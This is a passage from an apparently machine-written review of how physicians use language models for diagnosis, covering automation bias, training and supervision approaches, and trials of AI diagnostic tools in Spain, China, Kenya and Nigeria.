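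The protection covered only the diseases the physicians had studied, so a physician would need a separate exercise for each group of symptoms. Mamede and colleagues tested it after one week and expect physicians to need repeated sessions to keep the benefit. The misleading idea also came from a single earlier case, and no one argued for it. A language model can emphasise the findings that a wrong diagnosis shares with the right one, but a physician who knows the features that distinguish the two can still check for them.

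### Bias or missing knowledge

Educators disagree about whether diagnostic errors come mainly from bias or from gaps in knowledge. Croskerry and others think many errors begin with a quick, intuitive judgement that the physician fails to check. If so, slowing down and learning to recognise biases should help. Geoffrey Norman, a McMaster researcher who worked on Sherbino's trial, thinks both quick and careful reasoning produce errors, and that knowledge matters more. If he is right, training about specific diseases should work better than training about bias, which should achieve little.

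Reviews of past mistakes seem to support Croskerry, but it is easy to see bias in someone's reasoning after learning that they were wrong. Mamede and colleagues report that investigators found errors of reasoning in about 75% of the mistakes they examined in malpractice claims and patient records. Laura Zwaan, Norman and colleagues asked experts in diagnostic error to identify biases in cases that each had two equally likely diagnoses. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the physician's diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same.

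Diagnosis times give some support to Norman's view. If quick judgements caused most errors, physicians should be faster when they are wrong. In the experiment with 117 residents, correct diagnoses took an average of 115 seconds and incorrect ones took 129. This may only mean that easy cases are quicker to solve. In an exploratory analysis, residents who gave the diagnosis that the experiment was designed to plant were as quick as those who were right, as Croskerry would expect.

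The immunising experiment supports part of each view. Residents who hadn't studied the diseases did worse after reading a misleading case, so bias had an effect. They lost 76% of the available marks but gave the disease from that case in only 20% of their answers, so most of their mistakes had another cause. More importantly for training, knowledge of the diseases protected residents against the bias. Even when bias contributes to physicians' errors, they can benefit more from learning about diseases than about biases.

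O'Sullivan and Schofield argue that their cases required no advanced knowledge, but participants got about seven out of ten wrong. Even if bias caused most of those errors, their checklist didn't prevent them. The 2026 teaching guide nevertheless attributes errors largely to bias rather than missing knowledge, and recommends teaching students about biases.

This evidence suggests that a general warning about automation bias will do little by itself for physicians who use language models. It may make them more suspicious of every answer, but they also need a reason to reject a particular diagnosis. A physician who knows that a heart attack can cause shortness of breath without chest pain has such a reason when a model attributes a patient's shortness of breath to anxiety.

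Mamede and colleagues also distinguish training given beforehand from instructions that physicians follow while diagnosing. They write that before their experiment, only the instructions had reduced diagnostic errors, although Jenkins's trial appears to be an exception. Asking physicians to write a differential before consulting a model is such an instruction, so the failure of bias seminars is not evidence against it.

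### Training in the use of language models

Courses in AI literacy teach physicians how to question a model and evaluate its answers. The main evidence comes from two trials by a group in Lahore, Pakistan. The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 physicians, of whom 58 finished. According to LUMS, the university that led the research, all of them had 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes at least ten hours of training, with topics including prompting and evaluating output.

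The published abstract says that the gap between physicians with GPT-4o (71.4%) and those without it (42.6%) underscores the "critical need for AI education". But both groups took the course, so the trial measured the benefit of having the model and can't show whether the training added anything.

A comparison with the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues gives a rough indication of whether training helps. Physicians in that trial had no training in prompting, and access to GPT-4 closed only about 11% of the gap between their score and that of the model alone. In Lahore, access closed roughly 70% of the gap. The model alone scored about 83% there, 11.5 points more than the physicians who used it. Training could explain some of the difference between the trials, but the Lahore physicians also used a newer model and started from a much lower score, which gave them more reason to accept the model's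 advice.

Accepting more advice is useful when the model is usually right, but catching its errors is a different skill. The trial offers some evidence that physicians could catch errors. LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Ihsan Qazi, who led the research, says these involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Because the trial had no untrained group, we can't tell whether physicians noticed these because of the course or because of their medical knowledge.

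The group's second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included planted errors but also lacked an untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. To find out, researchers would need to train half of the physicians and give both halves the same mixture of right and wrong suggestions. They would also need to report results for right and wrong suggestions separately, because a course that made physicians trust the model more could raise their average score while making them worse at rejecting its mistakes.

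The researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences have since turned to reminders that appear while physicians are using a model. Their trial registration, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a study with 50 participants and ChatGPT-5.1. The reminders show the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

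### Supervising trainees who use AI

Trainees may need more help than qualified physicians because they know less medicine. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. The paper proposes DEFT-AI, a framework for the conversation between a supervisor and a trainee who has used AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI.

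Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a presentation for medical teachers, explains how a supervisor would review a trainee's use of AI. The supervisor first asks for the trainee's own reasoning and the prompts they typed, and separates the trainee's thinking from the model's output. The supervisor then asks which findings support and oppose the diagnosis, and whether the trainee read the sources the AI cited. Next, the trainee identifies where their reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right. The supervisor uses the answers to teach clinical reasoning and AI use, and ends with advice on using AI safely.

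Medical schools and specialty societies have adopted the DEFT-AI framework quickly. The University of California, San Francisco, offers a teaching resource on it, and the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology recommends it in a 2026 handout to counter automation bias and the loss of skills. According to Medical Brief, Abdulnour and colleagues developed the framework from more than 70 earlier publications. That gives it a reasonable theoretical basis, but it doesn't show that trainees who go through these conversations catch more errors.

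Asking for supporting and opposing findings is essentially deliberate reflection, which has a small average benefit. Asking about sources is sensible but may not be enough, since some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study read the cited passages and still accepted a wrong answer.

The first step is also harder when a trainee has consulted the model before thinking about the case, because the trainee may be unable to say which ideas were their own. A differential written beforehand would give the supervisor a record to compare with the model's answer. The framework can therefore complement the clinician-first order but would be a poor substitute for it.

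### Combining reflection with a differential written first

Writing a differential before consulting a model resembles the first step of deliberate reflection, in which physicians commit to their own answer. Reflection then requires them to look for evidence against it. Kostopoulou's group found that GPs who were certain of a first diagnosis tended to see neutral facts as support for it, and looking for contrary evidence might offset this. A physician who has already written down two findings that pneumonia doesn't explain should find it easier to give up pneumonia when a model suggests a clot in the lung.

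No published trial seems to have tested whether adding reflection to the clinician-first order helps physicians reject wrong suggestions. Everett and colleagues unintentionally came close, because their answer form led physicians in the clinician-first group to do a version of deliberate reflection before consulting GPT-4. But the AI-first group completed the same form after seeing the model's answer, and the researchers planted no errors. Their results therefore can't show whether physicians who list their reasons resist the model's mistakes better than physicians who list only diagnoses.

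A trial could compare four groups of physicians, all shown the same planted errors in a model's answers. One group would start with the model's answer. Two would write a differential before seeing it, and one of these would also list the findings for and against each diagnosis. The fourth would see the model's answer first and then list the findings for and against it. If the fourth group resisted the errors as well as the two that wrote a differential first, physicians could get suggestions early and still have some protection against the wrong ones.

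To save time, physicians could reflect only when their diagnosis differs from the model's. This would partly answer Pauker and Wong's question about when reflection is needed, and the physician would have two specific diagnoses to compare. But physicians would then never reflect when they and the model make the same mistake.

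## What happens in live consultations

In a vignette trial, researchers can collect a physician's differential before showing them the model's. Live consultations rarely separate these steps so clearly, because physicians form and test hypotheses while the patient talks and may tell the patient what they think before writing anything down. Whether the physician or the model goes first therefore depends on when the model's suggestions appear and what the physician has committed to by then.

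Researchers have tested software that makes suggestions during the visit, a report the physician reads beforehand, and a check that runs after the clinician enters something in the patient's record. None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to write a differential first, so comparisons between the three arrangements are indirect.

### Suggestions during the visit

In the Spanish study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, assigned at random, a separate AI assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with short reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the assistant also produced suggestions, but physicians never saw them. Physicians recorded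 their diagnoses only at the end, so those who were shown suggestions began seeing them before they had written down a diagnosis.

Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. These included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis alone was correct 9.2 points more often with the assistant, which could be due to chance.

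The benefit in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller. The researchers chose difficult cases and did not let physicians look anything up, with or without the assistant. Their affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and supplied it for the study. They have published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). Physicians in the unassisted consultations never saw the suggestion, so they and the assistant had made the same mistake independently. Shared error alone would produce about 70% of the agreement seen in assisted consultations, so 55.8% is not the rate at which physicians follow bad advice.

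Even the unassisted agreement may partly reflect the physician's influence, because the assistant worked from a conversation that the physician steered. A physician who suspected migraine and asked only about headaches would have given the assistant little information about anything else. The physician's hypothesis could therefore influence the assistant's, as it can when a physician pastes in a differential.

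The study's counts also allow a comparison with consultations in which the assistant was right. The last row is based on the assumption that physicians had matched the assistant's suggestion when both were right.

| Physician's first diagnosis | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
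| Was correct when the AI was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Physicians' agreement with the assistant's suggestions rose by about 17 points when they saw them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, so physicians do not seem to have been selective. They still benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than not. When it was wrong, they may have lost more than half of the correct first diagnoses they would otherwise have made. That estimate rests on only 20 correct answers, but supporters of having physicians write their own differential first expect this kind of harm.

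The assistant appeared to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points, and to lower accuracy by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers judged difficulty by how often unassisted physicians failed, with an average of only three unassisted attempts per case. A case that those physicians got wrong by chance would look hard, and the assistant would look useful on it.

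### A report before the visit

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which then wrote a report containing their history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses. The specialist spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report on the patient's phone before the two spoke.

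The chatbot gave physicians its diagnoses before they had met the patient or formed a hypothesis. Similar early support helped GPs in simulated consultations, but those GPs saw a long list of diagnoses, while the chatbot gave at most three. The shorter list should carry a higher risk of anchoring, although the chatbot also gave evidence for and against each diagnosis to reduce that risk.

Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions by training a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on patients who hadn't. On a sample of 876 notes, the classifier did no better than chance (P = .81). They call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

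The test could easily have missed adopted errors. If specialists had accepted a wrong diagnosis in 3% of the 576 sampled visits with PreA, about 17 notes would name the wrong disease, but they would look like any other note about that disease. A classifier that looks for a general difference between two sets of notes would be unlikely to find them. Specialists also couldn't paste the report's text into the record, because it was shown on the patient's phone, but they could still adopt its diagnosis in their own words.

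A separate comparison of diagnoses counted only how many each note contained, so it would not have detected a specialist replacing a correct diagnosis with the chatbot's wrong one. The trial also had no independent record of what was wrong with each patient.

The agreement between reports and notes doesn't settle the question either. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of sampled visits and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis to compare. When specialists did record one, it therefore agreed with the report more than nine times out of ten. This could be because the chatbot was usually right or because specialists usually followed it. To distinguish these explanations, the study would have needed control patients who also used the chatbot but whose specialists never saw the report, much as the Spanish researchers ran their assistant in the background.

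Some specialists evidently used the suggestions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. If the diagnoses were useful, they presumably sometimes changed what a specialist thought or did.

### A check after the clinician's entry

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks what clinicians enter in the record. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe independently. Of the arrangements used in routine care, this one is the closest to having clinicians write their own differential before consulting a model.

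With the first version of the tool, clinicians wrote their notes and then pressed a button for feedback from GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from 2024 and considered 115 of the tool's responses potentially harmful. Although clinicians had written their own notes first, the potentially harmful advice appeared to reach the final record in 67 of those cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42.

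Clinicians responded less to good advice. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the initial notes, but the tool's feedback reduced the risk in only 118 visits. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the tool's advice. The review had no comparison group, so some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without the tool. The Spanish results suggest that this could account for much of the apparent adoption.

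In the second version, GPT-4o automatically checks the entries so far each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious problem before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it.

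These checks can also affect the examination because they run throughout the visit, unlike late support in the British GP trial, which came only at the end. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, said the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist later confirmed the defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the second version across 39,849 visits, with about half of the clinicians randomly assigned to have it. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), or roughly one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

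These results from real patients are encouraging, but the raters judged written records. The tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, and a diagnosis may look more correct when it is well documented. Raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, clinicians ignored many alerts, and 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same in the comparison group, whose clinicians never saw the alerts. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors than the comparison group in the first month, a difference too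 small to rule out chance, and 16% fewer afterward.

Penda's early testing also showed that clinicians can commit themselves to a plan by explaining it to the patient. The company first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Running the check as soon as a clinician finished a section let them revise the plan before telling the patient. This suggests that a hospital adopting the clinician-first order should have physicians consult the model after writing their differential but before discussing it with the patient.

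### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

A later randomised trial of the same tool measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

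As in the earlier study, reviewers rated notes written with the tool more highly. The odds of a recorded diagnosis getting a better rating for appropriateness were 1.74 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36).

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the reviewers considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if all 195 fully followed alerts were among these, clinicians had ignored or only partly followed the advice in at least 521 of them, and most of that advice must have been sound. In this trial, clinicians who had already made an entry seem to have lost more by resisting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

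*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patients at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers with a three-year diploma saw each patient, wrote a complete plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

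The health workers changed their diagnoses in 41% of cases and their prescriptions in 54%, and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add urine and anaemia tests that came back negative.

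The feedback contained an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, following a recommendation was about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. If half of the recommendations help and half do harm, following a random third of them brings no improvement on average. Writing a full plan first did not make these health workers good at telling helpful recommendations from harmful ones.

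Physicians might do better than the health workers, who had much less training and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients. The examining physician's plan, used as the standard, could also be wrong. But the results are a reason to be cautious about the Kenyan studies, which judged diagnoses from written records, because notes can improve without reflecting the patient's condition more accurately.

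Part of the difficulty is that a model working from a clinician's notes can't use a symptom the clinician didn't ask about. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physicians had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

### Time

The effect on visit length depended on what the AI did. The first two rows below are averages and the last two are medians.

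| Arrangement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions during simulated visits, Spain | 5.5 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Chatbot report before the visit, China | 4.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Automatic checks, Kenya, first study | 13.0 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Automatic checks, Kenya, later trial | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

PreA saved specialists time by taking the history for them, though the figure excludes the 15 seconds they spent reading its report. Some of the saving could also have come from specialists settling on a diagnosis too soon, which the trial can't rule out because it didn't measure diagnostic accuracy. In the first Kenyan study, clinicians may have taken longer because Penda was pressing them to resolve alerts. The later trial added no such incentives.

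None of these figures includes the time needed to write a differential. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinician-first order added 57 to 92 seconds. That would lengthen an 11-minute visit in Kenya by 9% to 14% and a 4.4-minute visit in China by 22% to 35%. Listing only the diagnoses would be quicker than completing the trial's full form, but it would require less thought.

### Would clinicians really write a differential?

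Clinicians often skip steps that the software leaves to them. Penda clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in only 47% of consultations, although use grew and exceeded 60% at seven of the 16 clinics by the third month. Some wrote up the visit only after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the feedback came too late. In the Chinese trial, roughly three in ten sampled notes had no specialist diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's. Physicians who don't record a final diagnosis in a four-minute visit are unlikely to list three possible diagnoses before consulting a model.

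Software could withhold the model's answer until the physician has typed something, but that would not ensure a serious attempt. A physician in a hurry could enter "viral illness" for every patient with a fever. Even in the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians skipped giving their own answers, and clinicians in the kidney-disease trial may have put less effort into their first answers because they could revise them.

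No study of live care has measured how often clinicians would enter a token differential diagnosis before consulting a language model. Such an entry would take time without adding much independent thought, and it could still influence the model's answer if the software included it in the prompt.

The least burdensome option may be to use something clinicians already write. The automatic version of AI Consult checks the diagnosis after the clinician enters it, so it needs no extra form. The clinician then has a recorded opinion to compare with the AI's, but it is usually a single diagnosis rather than a differential, and alerts about the history may already have influenced it. A hospital could reserve written differentials for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain or who have returned without improving, since the extra minute is easier to justify for them. However, physicians who are wrongly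 confident in a diagnosis would still skip the differential for some of the patients who need it most.

Penda ranked clinicians by how often they left red alerts unresolved, which helped get sound warnings noticed. But a clinician can lower that rate by accepting every alert, including the roughly 4% that reviewers in the later trial considered unsafe or inappropriate. Hospitals would have a fairer measure if they also credited clinicians for rejecting an alert when they record a good reason.
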